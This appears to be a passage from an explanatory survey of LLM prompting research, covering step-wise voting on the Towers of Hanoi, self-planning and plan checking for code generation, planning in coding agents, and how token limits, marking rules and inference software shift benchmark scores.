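Splitting a task into separate calls makes each step short enough to repeat and check, but errors still compound because every call can fail. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for the 20 disks in their experiment. Models that write out all the moves in one response usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost always fail with more.

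Meyerson and colleagues called the model separately for each move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new positions, which went into the next prompt.

For each move, the program collected replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

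pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a million. That gives a 34% chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling a task's length adds few votes per step.

The program also threw away replies that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. In replies longer than about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around 1 in 1,000 to around 1 in 10. Such replies were rare, so removing them barely changed the average error rate. It mainly reduced the number of moves whose first two votes were both wrong, since repeated errors can lead voting to select a wrong answer.

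The system completed the puzzle without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. A lead of three votes was enough because the model's error rate was well below 1%. The more advanced reasoning models the researchers tried had similar error rates on single moves and would have cost more.

Voting on small steps works better than voting on large ones. If one model call covers many moves, two replies agree only when every move is the same, so matches become rare. According to the researchers' formula, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

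Meyerson and colleagues say they chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a long series of steps. They accept that a short program can solve it.

The experiment also didn't test whether a model could divide the task on its own, because people had decided what counted as a step and supplied the strategy. The researchers have begun to test a version that makes its own splits, and early results on multiplying large numbers are promising.

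Voting also depends on the right answer being the most likely one. If a model tends to repeat the same mistake, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. Some moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds. Counting votes was easy because two correct moves are identical, whereas two good paragraphs or programs seldom are. It is also unclear which important tasks can't be divided into steps this small.

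### Failures and their signs

A model can follow its plan perfectly and still give the wrong answer because the plan is wrong. In the apple problem, a model might plan only to add 5 and 2, which correctly gives Anna's 7 apples but not the total. In a failure like this, every step is sound, but the response answers a different question. You can check whether planning is the problem by writing correct plans by hand for a few failed questions and having the model carry them out. If the answers become right, the planning needs attention, but if they stay wrong, the model can't do the subtasks.

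Separate calls can lose information that a later step needs. If the last apple prompt contains only "Anna has 7 apples. How many do they have together?", it omits Elsa's 5 apples. Typical signs of this problem are invented values, requests for missing details and answers that ignore a condition from the original question. Putting the full problem back into every prompt is a quick test for it.

Leaving text out can sometimes be harmless, though. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5 mini extract the facts from mathematics problems and gave Qwen3 models only those facts. Accuracy stayed about the same except in the smallest model, and responses shrank to between a third and a half of their usual length. The facts have to be complete, because the Qwen3 models can't recover anything GPT-5 mini missed.

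Subtasks that run in parallel can produce contradictory results. One call might use prices as if they include tax while another adds it. Yang and colleagues describe such conflicts as a common problem when a program combines independent results. Stating shared assumptions in every prompt may prevent some of them. When subtasks run in order, a wrong result can be carried into every later call, so it helps to log each intermediate answer and find the first wrong one.

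One sign of needless splitting is that calls and tokens increase but accuracy doesn't. On GSM8K, the branching plan used about five times as many tokens as zero-shot CoT and scored 2.7 points lower. Another sign is a plan that restates the question or contains steps such as "understand the problem" and "give the answer". Merging neighbouring subtasks and rerunning the same questions will show whether the split helped.

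## Planning before writing code

A program already spells out every step of a solution, so writing a detailed chain of thought first may duplicate that work. In self-planning, the model writes a short plan instead and leaves the detail to the code. In 2023 this helped Codex more than detailed steps did. Later evaluations showed smaller gains and some losses. Testing and repairing the program usually helps more than planning alone.

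### Why a plan should be easier to write

Jiang and colleagues argue that a chain of thought and a program describe the same solution in two languages. If the chain of thought covers every detail, writing it is about as hard as writing the code.

One of their examples is a function that moves each letter four places along the alphabet, so "hi" becomes "lm". The plan has three steps: set up the alphabet and the shift, shift each letter of the input, and return the result. The detailed chain of thought has nine steps, including one that subtracts 26 when a position runs past the end of the alphabet. The body of the correct program also has nine lines, which closely match those steps. The plan is easier to write because it leaves out the wrap-around from z to a, but that is the trickiest part, and the plan doesn't help with it.

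The two calls in self-planning are:

1. Planning. The prompt contains eight example problems with plans written by people, but no code. The new problem goes last, and the model writes a plan for it.
2. Implementation. The model receives the new problem with its plan attached and writes the whole program.

If x is the problem, C the examples, y the plan and z the program, the method relies on the product

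P(z | y, x) · P(y | x, C).

The first factor is the probability of writing that program from that plan, and the second is the probability of writing the plan. An exact calculation of the program's probability would sum this product over every possible plan. Self-planning uses only one plan, so it has no alternative if that plan is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues give four rules for writing the example plans:

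1. Use a numbered list with one step per item.
2. Make each step a single, easy subtask that starts with a verb.
3. Keep the steps short and general. "Check if a number is prime" is enough, without the method for checking.
4. Put the steps in order, with "if" and "loop" where the plan needs them.

Their main illustration is a function that returns the n-th number that is both prime and in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the previous two. The first five answers are 2, 3, 5, 13 and 89. With a counter that starts at n, the plan is:

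1. Create a function that checks whether a number is prime.
2. Generate the Fibonacci sequence.
3. Check each number in the sequence, and lower the counter by one for every prime.
4. When the counter reaches 0, return the current number.

With a four-step plan, code-davinci-002 wrote the prime check as a separate function and used it. When it answered directly, it copied the five sample answers from the problem and then calculated ordinary Fibonacci numbers without checking for primes. However, this problem is one of the eight worked examples, and a person wrote its plan, so it is more useful as an illustration of a plan than as evidence that the model can plan.

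### Results with code-davinci-002

The table shows pass@1 in percent. HumanEval-ET and MBPP-ET contain the same problems as HumanEval and MBPP, with over 100 extra tests for each.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no examples | 48.1 | 37.2 | 49.8 | 37.7 |
| Direct answering, with examples | 52.6 | 44.2 | 53.5 | 38.2 |
| CoT prompting | 53.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 39.6 |
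| Self-planning | 60.3 | 46.2 | 55.7 | 41.9 |
| Plans derived from the correct code | 74.4 | 57.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |

Eight HumanEval problems served as worked examples, leaving 156 for testing. Self-planning solved about 94 of them and CoT prompting 84. With the extra tests, the numbers fell to about 72 and 71, so self-planning's lead shrank from ten problems to one. On MBPP, self-planning led by about five problems out of 427. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller there because some of the problem descriptions are too vague even for people.

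The CoT baseline was also unusually detailed. To make its worked examples, the researchers had a model write detailed comments for correct programs, then edited the comments into numbered steps. The study therefore compared short plans with almost line-by-line descriptions of the code, which are only one form of CoT prompting.

The last row of the table shows how much a better plan could help. A model wrote the plans in that row from the correct program, so they may contain hints that a planner wouldn't normally have. Even with these plans, code-davinci-002 failed about a quarter of the HumanEval problems.

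### Where the plans helped

GPT-4 rated the difficulty of each HumanEval problem, and the researchers reviewed its ratings. Self-planning helped more on the two harder groups:

| Difficulty | Direct answering | CoT prompting | Self-planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65.2 | 68.1 | 71.2 |
| Medium | 36.2 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| High | 31.1 | 37.3 | 50.2 |

Self-planning helped most on problems that combine several goals, such as finding numbers that are both prime and Fibonacci. Of 58 such problems, the model solved 11 with direct answering, 18 with CoT prompting and 40 with self-planning. It also wrote 37 helper functions with self-planning, compared with 9 and 1 for the other two methods, which suggests that the plans led it to divide the work.

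These counts also suggest that planning lowered accuracy on the other 98 problems, which each have a single goal. If the counts come from the same runs as the main results, self-planning solved only about 54 of those problems, while direct answering solved 64 and CoT prompting 66.

Self-planning also helps only if the model can write a useful plan. With four worked examples, self-planning raised the score of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, from 55.1% to 65.4%. It lowered the score of code-cushman-001, a 13-billion-parameter code model, from 34.0% to 30.1%. Code-cushman-001 could follow good plans even though it couldn't write them, and it scored 44.9% when code-davinci-002 wrote the plans.

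Self-planning's advantage over direct answering nearly disappeared when the model had ten attempts at each problem. Pass@10 was 76.3% with self-planning, 75.0% with direct answering and 68.6% with CoT prompting. All ten programs for a problem followed the same plan, which may have limited their variety. A developer who can test many programs and keep one that works therefore has less reason to ask the model for a plan first.

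### Variants and token counts

Jiang and colleagues also varied the form of the plan and the number of calls. This table gives HumanEval pass@1 and the average tokens per problem, including the prompt.

| Variant | Pass@1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, then code written piece by piece | 28.2 | 2,372 |
| Direct answering | 48.1 | 172 |
| Zero-shot CoT in two calls | 50.6 | 887 |
| Self-planning with one worked example | 53.2 | 625 |
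| CoT prompting | 53.9 | 2,461 |
| Plan written as a paragraph | 55.8 | 1,895 |
| Plan, then CoT, then code | 56.4 | 4,733 |
| Self-planning with four worked examples | 59.0 | 1,162 |
| Self-planning with eight worked examples | 60.3 | 1,996 |
| Very short plan | 61.5 | 1,755 |
| Plan and code in one call | 62.8 | 2,460 |

The three highest scores are only four problems apart, so they don't show which of those variants is best. A plan can be as short as "Alphabet, bias 4". Writing the plan and the code in one call requires worked examples that include code, which take more effort to prepare.

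The larger differences are more informative. Writing the code piece by piece failed because the model often didn't stop at the right point after each step. Adding a detailed chain of thought to the plan more than doubled the number of tokens and lowered the score, perhaps because each extra layer of reasoning is another chance to make a mistake.

Most of the tokens self-planning uses are in the prompt. The model wrote an average of 111 tokens per problem, compared with 42 when it answered directly. Some of the extra text may also be useful to people, since ten developers who rated code for 50 tasks found the self-planned code the most readable.

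### Later tests of self-planning

Yeo, Hwang and Ma (2025) tested self-planning on newer models in *Chain of Grounded Objectives*. The table shows pass@1 with direct answering, then with self-planning. LiveCodeBench collects recent programming contest problems, and the Llama models in that column are version 3.1.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 → 60.1 | 53.5 → 67.9 | 26.0 → 30.0 |
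| Llama 3 70B | 76.9 → 79.5 | 72.7 → 81.5 | 41.5 → 48.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71.6 → 72.7 | 84.3 → 82.6 | 35.5 → 38.3 |

The Llama models improved on every benchmark, but planning may not explain the whole gain. Giving Llama 3 8B three solved examples without plans raised its MBPP score to 64.8%, which achieved most of the improvement seen with self-planning.

GPT-3.5-Turbo solved about seven fewer MBPP problems when it planned first. In *Planning-Driven Programming*, Lei, Chang and colleagues (2024) found a gain of 1.8 points for the same model on a different selection of MBPP problems. Both teams found small losses when they added stricter tests, so the effect of planning on GPT-3.5-Turbo's MBPP score is close to zero and could be positive or negative.

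On LiveCodeBench, self-planning helped with medium problems but not hard ones, whereas in 2023 the hardest problems had gained most. It raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on medium problems from 22.6% to 28.6% but lowered its score on hard ones from 20.0% to 16.7%. Llama 3.1 70B also gained on medium problems and lost slightly on hard ones. The scores are consistent with a set of 90 hard problems, which would mean that GPT-3.5-Turbo solved about three fewer with self-planning and Llama about one fewer.

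Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, found a larger loss on MHPP, a set of 210 mostly hard Python problems. Self-planning raised DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's score on HumanEval from 48.1% to 54.2%, but lowered its score on MHPP from 23.3% (49 problems) to 19.0% (40 problems). Zero-shot CoT lowered both scores, to 40.8% on HumanEval and 16.2% on MHPP. The self-planning prompt had only two worked examples, and the researchers suspect that a fixed prompt doesn't suit such varied problems.

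They also give an example in which written reasoning led to the wrong algorithm. The task was to find the smallest number of products whose prices add up to exactly n dollars. When the model answered directly, it wrote a program that considered every combination. When it reasoned first, it settled on a greedy method that keeps subtracting prices from the total. If products cost $1, $3 and $4 and the total were $6, for example, taking the most expensive product first would give 4 + 1 + 1, or three products, but 3 + 3 would need only two.

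Their own method, UnCert-CoT, reasons only when the model is unsure how to begin a line of code. One version measures uncertainty as

U = 1 − (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. If they are 0.9 and 0.05, U is 0.15 and the model continues without reasoning. If they are 0.4 and 0.35, U is 0.95 and the model writes several possible lines with reasoning, and the program keeps the one with the highest confidence. This version scored 56.1% on HumanEval and 25.7% on MHPP. When the researchers set the threshold for reasoning below 0.1, so that the model reasoned at most lines, it did worse than with direct answering.

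### Outlines based on code structure

Yeo and colleagues proposed an alternative to self-planning in which the model writes objectives before the code. An objective states what the program has to achieve, not how. With Llama 3 8B, this method scored 62.4% on HumanEval, 2.3 points above self-planning. It also scored slightly higher than self-planning in most of their other tests, but 2 points lower with Llama 3.1 8B on LiveCodeBench.

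Structured CoT, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, stays closer to the code by having the model outline its solution using sequences, branches and loops. For the prime Fibonacci problem, an outline might loop through the sequence, lower the counter if a number is prime, and return that number when the counter reaches 0. Another method, Modularization-of-Thought, divides the problem into small independent modules.

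Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025) collected published results in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* and found that methods based on code structure often scored higher than planning methods. They suggest that models do better with loops, branches and functions because these patterns are common in the training data. Methods that run the program and use the result to correct it usually scored higher still.

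This is weak evidence about structure itself. Pujar and colleagues compared scores only within the same model, but the scores come from separate papers that used different prompts and testing programs. They also count Yeo and colleagues' objectives as structured, although an objective doesn't have to mention a loop or a branch, and the rules for self-planning allow both.

### Step-by-step prompts and small code models

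Even a one-line request to reason can seriously harm small models' coding performance. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) added the comment "Think step by step before implementing" to programming problems. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. The table shows how the comment changed the HumanEval scores of Qwen2.5-Coder models, in percent.

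| Parameters | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.8 → 23.2 | 64.6 → 49.4 |
| 7 billion | 17.7 → 34.1 | 84.1 → 83.5 |
| 14 billion | 15.9 → 44.5 | 84.1 → 86.6 |

The changes for the two larger instruction-trained models are too small to distinguish from chance. The larger base models gained a lot but still scored far below the instruction-trained models, so the gain matters little to someone choosing a model. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B hardly changed in either its base or its instruction-trained version.

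Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that about a third of the loss in the smallest instruction-trained model came from the limit of 512 tokens per response. The comment increased the average response from 227 tokens to 339, and the share of responses that reached the limit before completing the code rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of those incomplete programs passed. The rest of the loss came from complete responses, whose pass rate fell from about 67% to 52%, so a higher limit alone wouldn't eliminate it.

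The smallest instruction-trained model scored lower on half of HumanEval with the step-by-step comment, but not when asked for a plan. It solved 39 of 82 problems with no comment, 28 with the step-by-step comment and 40 with "Plan your solution before coding". The scores don't show whether the model wrote a plan when asked.

Factors other than model size also matter. In Kurtulush's test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost almost nothing, while the general-purpose Qwen-2.5-7B lost far more on the same benchmark. The code model's training or the wording of the prompts may explain the difference.

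### Checking the plan against tests

If a problem comes with sample tests, the model can try out its plan on them before writing any code. Lei and colleagues built this into a system called LPW, which works as follows:

1. The model writes a plan in the same way as in self-planning.
2. It works through the plan on each sample test and records the result of every step. If the final result is wrong, it revises the plan.
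3. It checks the recorded results for mistakes, then writes the program.
4. If the program fails a sample test, the model compares the values inside the running program with its recorded results, finds where they differ, and repairs the code.

In one problem, the function must return the k largest numbers in a list, in sorted order. The correct output for the sample test is −4, −3, 5. GPT-3.5 first planned to sort the list from largest to smallest and return the first k numbers, which gives 5, −3, −4. Working through the test revealed the mistake, and the model added a step to reverse the result. Its first program left out that step, but the recorded results showed what was missing.

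Lei and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are GPT-3.5's scores, in percent:

| Version | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 74.4 | 67.4 |
| Self-planning | 77.4 | 69.2 |
| Checked plan, no repair of the program | 79.9 | 72.2 |
| Repair of the program, no plan | 86.0 | 73.0 |
| Unchecked plan and repair | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| Checked plan and repair | 89.0 | 76.0 |

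When the model could repair its program, an unchecked plan added almost nothing to its score. Checking the plan added about 3 points on each benchmark. On HumanEval, most of the improvement over direct answering came from repair.

LPW also helped GPT-4o, raising its score from 91.5% to 98.2% on HumanEval and from 41.7% to 62.6% on APPS, a harder set of problems. Using the same number of tokens to generate more programs gave a lower score on APPS. That number was large, as the reported accuracy per token implies an average of about 145,000 tokens per problem. LPW also depends on good sample tests, because a plan can pass one test and still mishandle other inputs. Giving GPT-3.5 three sample tests instead of one raised its score on MBPP-ET from 57.6% to 62.0%.

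*Self-Guided Planning and Repair Framework for Code Generation (Student Abstract)* (Kang, Chen and Yen, 2026) describes Self-PR, which combines planning with repair. Self-PR groups similar tasks, stores plans for them, and trains a selector to choose a plan for each new task. The model then revises wrong programs over several rounds of feedback. Self-PR beat Modularization-of-Thought by 4.9% on HumanEval and 5.5% on MBPP, but these gains combine the effects of choosing plans and repairing programs, so we can't tell from them how much the plans contributed.

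### Plans for current coding agents

Most of the tests so far involved writing a single function or a short program. A coding agent instead works through a whole project, reading files, editing code and running commands over many steps. Researchers often test agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported by users of Python projects.

*DCAS* (2026) reports the experiment closest to self-planning. It ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, in Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code. The model solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified without a separate planning step and 48.2% after writing its own plans, a gain of 27 problems. Plans from a much larger Qwen model raised the score only to 49.2%, but plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it to about 15 points above the score without planning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done much of the problem-solving in its plans, as code-davinci-002 probably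 did for code-cushman-001.

*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 175 LiveCodeBench problems, with thinking turned off. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 66.9% when it wrote both the plan and the program. When two much smaller Qwen models each wrote the program from GPT-5.6-Sol's plan, they scored 68.0% and 71.0%. A developer could therefore pay for a strong model to write a short plan and use a cheaper one for the code. The result doesn't show whether GPT-5.6-Sol itself benefits from a written plan, because it wrote one in both setups.

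*SlopCodeBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks where they repeatedly extend their own code, compares a plain prompt with one that includes "Before coding plan out what you need to implement". The results for three OpenAI models, GPT 5.3 Codex, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5, were mixed. For GPT 5.5, the planning prompt raised one of the benchmark's scores from 66.8 to 67.3 but lowered another from 28.1 to 24.0. All three models ran at high reasoning effort, so they may already have been planning without the instruction.

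Plans seem more useful when the agent can revise them after seeing results. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) tested agents that write small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. A separate planning step lowered performance when the planner received no feedback from earlier attempts. With feedback, planning helped, especially for models weaker at reasoning. Misleading feedback made results worse.

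Many agents also follow a fixed plan that a developer has put in the prompt. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source agent, with four models that included GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix. They score how closely an agent follows the plan as

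(coverage × order × focus)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carries out, order is the share that appear in the right sequence, and focus falls if the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, changes it and then stops scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63.

All four models solved more problems with the standard plan than without one, and reminding them of it every five steps helped further. Removing a phase from the plan worsened results even when the model usually skipped that phase. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan, and adding sensible-sounding phases early on could also lower the success rate if they didn't fit the way the model normally worked.

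Without a plan, a weaker agent may fail to reach the right file. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), removing the planning feature from an agent using Nemotron-3 30B raised the share of failures that occurred before the agent reached the right file from 56.3% to 73.8%. Stronger models may not need that help, so a fixed plan is worth retesting whenever the agent's model changes.

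## Comparing the methods fairly

Scores from separate papers can't show which prompting method is best, because the papers also differ in their models, wording, token limits and answer-scoring programs. A fair comparison tests every method on the same model and questions and keeps everything else as equal as possible.

On GSM8K, Auto-CoT scored 47.9% in the paper that introduced it. PS+, the longer Plan-and-Solve prompt, scored 59.3% in its own paper, but on a newer version of GPT-3. When Wang and colleagues ran Auto-CoT on that version too, it scored 57.1%, so about 9 of the 11 points between the original scores came from the newer model.

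### One model, many scores

The score can vary widely even when the model and benchmark stay the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed one part of the test at a time. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, changed only the inference software, the program that runs the model. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy in percent.

| What changed | Model and benchmark | Lowest | Highest |
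|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit, from 8 to 1,024 | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 93.2 |
| Rule for finding the answer | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 54.6 | 90.4 |
| Order of the same five examples | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 35.8 | 69.8 |
| Prompt format and way of reading the answer letter | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 21.1 | 77.2 |
| Inference software | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 61.9 | 78.5 |

Limits more plausible than 8 tokens can also lower accuracy in mathematics. When the limit rose from 256 to 512 tokens, the share of responses that reached it fell from 59% to 3%, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 92.0%. A tight limit hurts the methods that write the most. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B used all 256 tokens for reasoning and scored 8.4%.

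For the second row, Verma applied three marking rules to identical responses. Taking the last number in each response gave the highest score. A rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign gave the lowest, because it often picked up an intermediate result. Written reasoning contains many intermediate results, so a loose rule like this is likely to lower scores more for CoT prompting than for direct answering. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested 36 models and found that pattern-matching rules lowered many of their measured scores and changed their ranking.

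The 21.1% on MMLU came from a program that compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of the response, although the prompt format didn't reliably put the answer there. The same kind of mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so readers can't correct published scores by a standard amount.

Inference software usually matters less than the table suggests. Pape and colleagues found the same ranking of models as with their reference software in 19 of 20 combinations of software and benchmark. The exception involved two models with similar scores, and the scores of prompting methods are often just as close. Papers seldom give enough detail for readers to check whether the software affected the results. Pape and colleagues also surveyed papers, and according to Verma, only about 36% of those that ran models locally and released no code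 named the software.

### ReasonLab: eight prompts on the same questions

In *ReasonLab* (July 2026), Preet, Lin and Patel avoided most of these problems by running eight prompts under one set of rules. They used ten multiple-choice datasets with about 4,300 questions on medicine, physics, mathematics, industrial sensors and general knowledge.

All eight prompts ran on 12 models. Eight of the models, from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families, had no reasoning setting turned on. The other four, two GPT-OSS models and two Qwen3 models, reasoned before answering regardless of the prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

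| Prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: give only the letter | 48.27 | 70.84 |
| CoT: think step by step | 52.68 | 70.69 |
| CoT in the role of a reliability engineer | 52.52 | 70.33 |
| CoT with "inductive reasoning" | 52.19 | 70.67 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 52.88 | 70.32 |
| Analogical: invent and solve similar questions first | 52.96 | 70.46 |
| The question repeated | 47.12 | 70.45 |
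| Write a background document first | 47.17 | 67.89 |

With reasoning off, the five prompts that ask for reasoning beat the direct prompt by 3.9 to 4.7 points. The differences among the five, at most 0.77 points, were not statistically significant. With reasoning on, none of the five differed from the direct prompt by more than 0.51 points, which fits the Wharton finding that reasoning models gain little from being told to think step by step. The background document lowered accuracy by almost 3 points, perhaps because the model can introduce errors into it and then rely on them.

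Preet and colleagues suggest that the five prompts all work by getting the model to write out reasoning before it answers. Repeating the question made the prompt longer without asking for reasoning and didn't help, which supports this explanation.

The two columns come from different models, so the gap of about 20 points between them doesn't measure the value of reasoning. The averages also give every dataset equal weight, although one has 30 questions and another has 779. The 30-question set is the only one on mathematics, where Sprague and colleagues found the largest gains from written steps. A gain of 4 points is therefore a reasonable guide for mixed multiple-choice questions but probably too low for calculation.

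The significance tests treat the 80 combinations of model and dataset as independent, which probably makes the p-values too small, because the eight models answered the same questions. The direction of the effect is still clear, because each of the five reasoning prompts beat the direct prompt in 55 to 64 of the 80 combinations.

### Turning reasoning on and raising the budget

Preet and colleagues also varied the reasoning setting while keeping the direct prompt. They first checked the usage records to see whether turning reasoning off actually stopped it. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they requested no reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no off setting, which left two models for a clean comparison. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score from 61.2% to 73.9%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's only from 68.1% to 70.2%.

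Raising the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.1 points across four models, which used 7% to 20% of the larger budget on average. Claude Sonnet 4 used 406 reasoning tokens per question at the lower setting and scored the same as it did with none.

The researchers conclude that the prompt matters little compared with turning reasoning on. That holds for GPT-5.4, which gained 12.7 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.1, less than a CoT prompt added on the models without reasoning. They also tested GPT-5.4 only with the direct prompt, so a CoT prompt might have achieved much of its gain with reasoning still off.

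### How the marking rule moved one prompt by 30 points

ReasonLab uses one program to mark responses to all eight prompts. Each response must give its answer in a short machine-readable block, and the program reads the last block if there are several. Using the last block hardly affects the marks for seven of the prompts, but it is decisive for the analogical prompt.

With that prompt, the model answers three invented practice questions in the same format before the real one, so a response that follows the instructions contains four answer blocks. Scoring the first block instead of the last means grading a practice question, and accuracy falls from 52.96% to 22.50%. The prompt goes from the best of the eight to by far the worst, although the responses are the same. For the other prompts, the same choice changes accuracy by 0.1 points on average. Applying one rule to every method is therefore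 fair only if the rule suits each method's format.

The analogical prompt was also at a disadvantage because its template mentions sensors and failure modes, and the researchers used it unchanged for medicine and mathematics. They followed published templates throughout without adjusting them to the models, so careful tuning might raise some of the scores.

ReasonLab covers only multiple-choice questions and doesn't include Auto-CoT. It has only one response to each question, so it can't measure how much a model's answers vary between runs. Its newest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and neither ran with all eight prompts.

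### Comparisons that include Auto-CoT

The 2023 Plan-and-Solve paper compares CoT prompting, Auto-CoT and a plan-first method, PS+, on the same model. On six arithmetic datasets, zero-shot CoT averaged 70.4% accuracy, Auto-CoT 75.9%, PS+ 76.7% and manual CoT 77.6%. PS+ beat Auto-CoT on four of the six, while Auto-CoT led on MultiArith (95.5% to 91.8%) and SVAMP (78.1% to 75.7%).

Wang and colleagues call the comparison unfair because PS+ had no worked examples and the other two methods did. But they also tried several wordings of their own prompt, which gave PS+ an advantage. The test used one version of GPT-3 and did not include direct answering. There appears to be no published comparison of all three methods on a current model.

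Later studies leave out one of the three. Seßler, Rong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Math Reasoning Tasks*, tested CoT prompting and Auto-CoT but no plan-first method. These are their pass@3 scores for GSM8K, in percent:

| Model | Zero-shot CoT | Manual CoT | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 78 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 97 | 97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57 | 63 | 67 |
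| Llama 3 70B | 81 | 87 | 92 |

Auto-CoT ranked first or tied for first on three models and ranked last on GPT-3.5. The researchers wrote any missing reasoning by hand, so the method was not fully automatic.

Some of the differences between methods may come from how the answers were marked. On AQuA, which has five options per question, both Llama models had a pass@3 of about 25% with zero-shot CoT. Three independent random guesses would include the right option 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so the marking program probably failed to read many of the answers. Pass@3 also favours methods whose answers vary, since only one of the three has to be right.

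*Program of Equations Thoughts to Solve Algebra Word Problems* (2025) compares Auto-CoT with zero-shot CoT on four sets of algebra problems. With GPT-3.5, Auto-CoT led by 0.4 to 4.9 points, even though zero-shot CoT used the most common of 40 answers and Auto-CoT used only one. With Llama 3 8B, Auto-CoT led by 0.4 to 2 points.

The two zero-shot methods are harder to tell apart. *Hierarchical Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested zero-shot CoT and Plan-and-Solve, but not Auto-CoT, on 13 models and several mathematics benchmarks. On four of these models, the two methods' average scores differed by at most 0.6 points, and each method scored higher on two.

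### When a prompt helps one model and harms another

An average over several models can hide opposite effects. In *RCCM* (Reasoning-Control Capability Mismatch, October 2026), Zhang and Zhang tested nine methods on five small open models, using 120 mathematics questions. One method, Chain of Draft, asks for reasoning steps of at most five words. The table compares it with ordinary CoT prompting, in numbers of questions.

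| Model | Right with CoT | Right with Chain of Draft | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini Reasoning | 83 | 98 | 20 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69 | 60 | 15 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88 | 56 | 5 | 37 |

The models had different token limits, from 1,024 for Llama to 4,096 for Phi. Zhang and Zhang therefore ran Qwen, Llama and another model, Gemma 3 4B, on 500 new problems with a common limit of 2,048 tokens. Chain of Draft scored 17 to 33 points below CoT prompting on all three. This test did not include Phi, the only model that had clearly gained from Chain of Draft.

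To find out why short reasoning helped Phi, they compared a request for full reasoning with one for "at most 3 short reasoning lines" on 60 further questions. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the short version raised the number of right answers from 37 to 45. For seven of the eight additional right answers, the full response had hit the limit and the shorter one had finished. Over three runs, the gain averaged 18.3 percentage points at that limit and 6.7 at 4,096 tokens. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from finishing in time rather than from better reasoning.

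If so, Phi should also improve when it reasons in full but has some tokens reserved for the answer. In a separate test on the same questions, reserving 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 38 to 50, while the short prompt reached 41. Reserving tokens used about nine times as many input tokens, because the program had to send the unfinished reasoning back to the model.

The marking program also sometimes accepted a number from the middle of unfinished reasoning as the answer. When one researcher checked whether each response gave a correct final answer, the scores changed from 37 and 45 to 44 and 48. The gap between the new scores is small enough to be due to chance.

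Qwen followed the request for short reasoning far too literally and typically wrote only 4 or 5 tokens, barely enough for the answer, while Phi wrote about 940. The same prompt in effect produced CoT from Phi and a direct answer from Qwen, and Qwen's accuracy fell by more than 50 points. Reading a few responses before scoring would have revealed this.

All of these models are small, and the questions cover only mathematics in English. The results don't establish which prompt to use for a larger model, but they are a good reason to repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

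### Matching the budget

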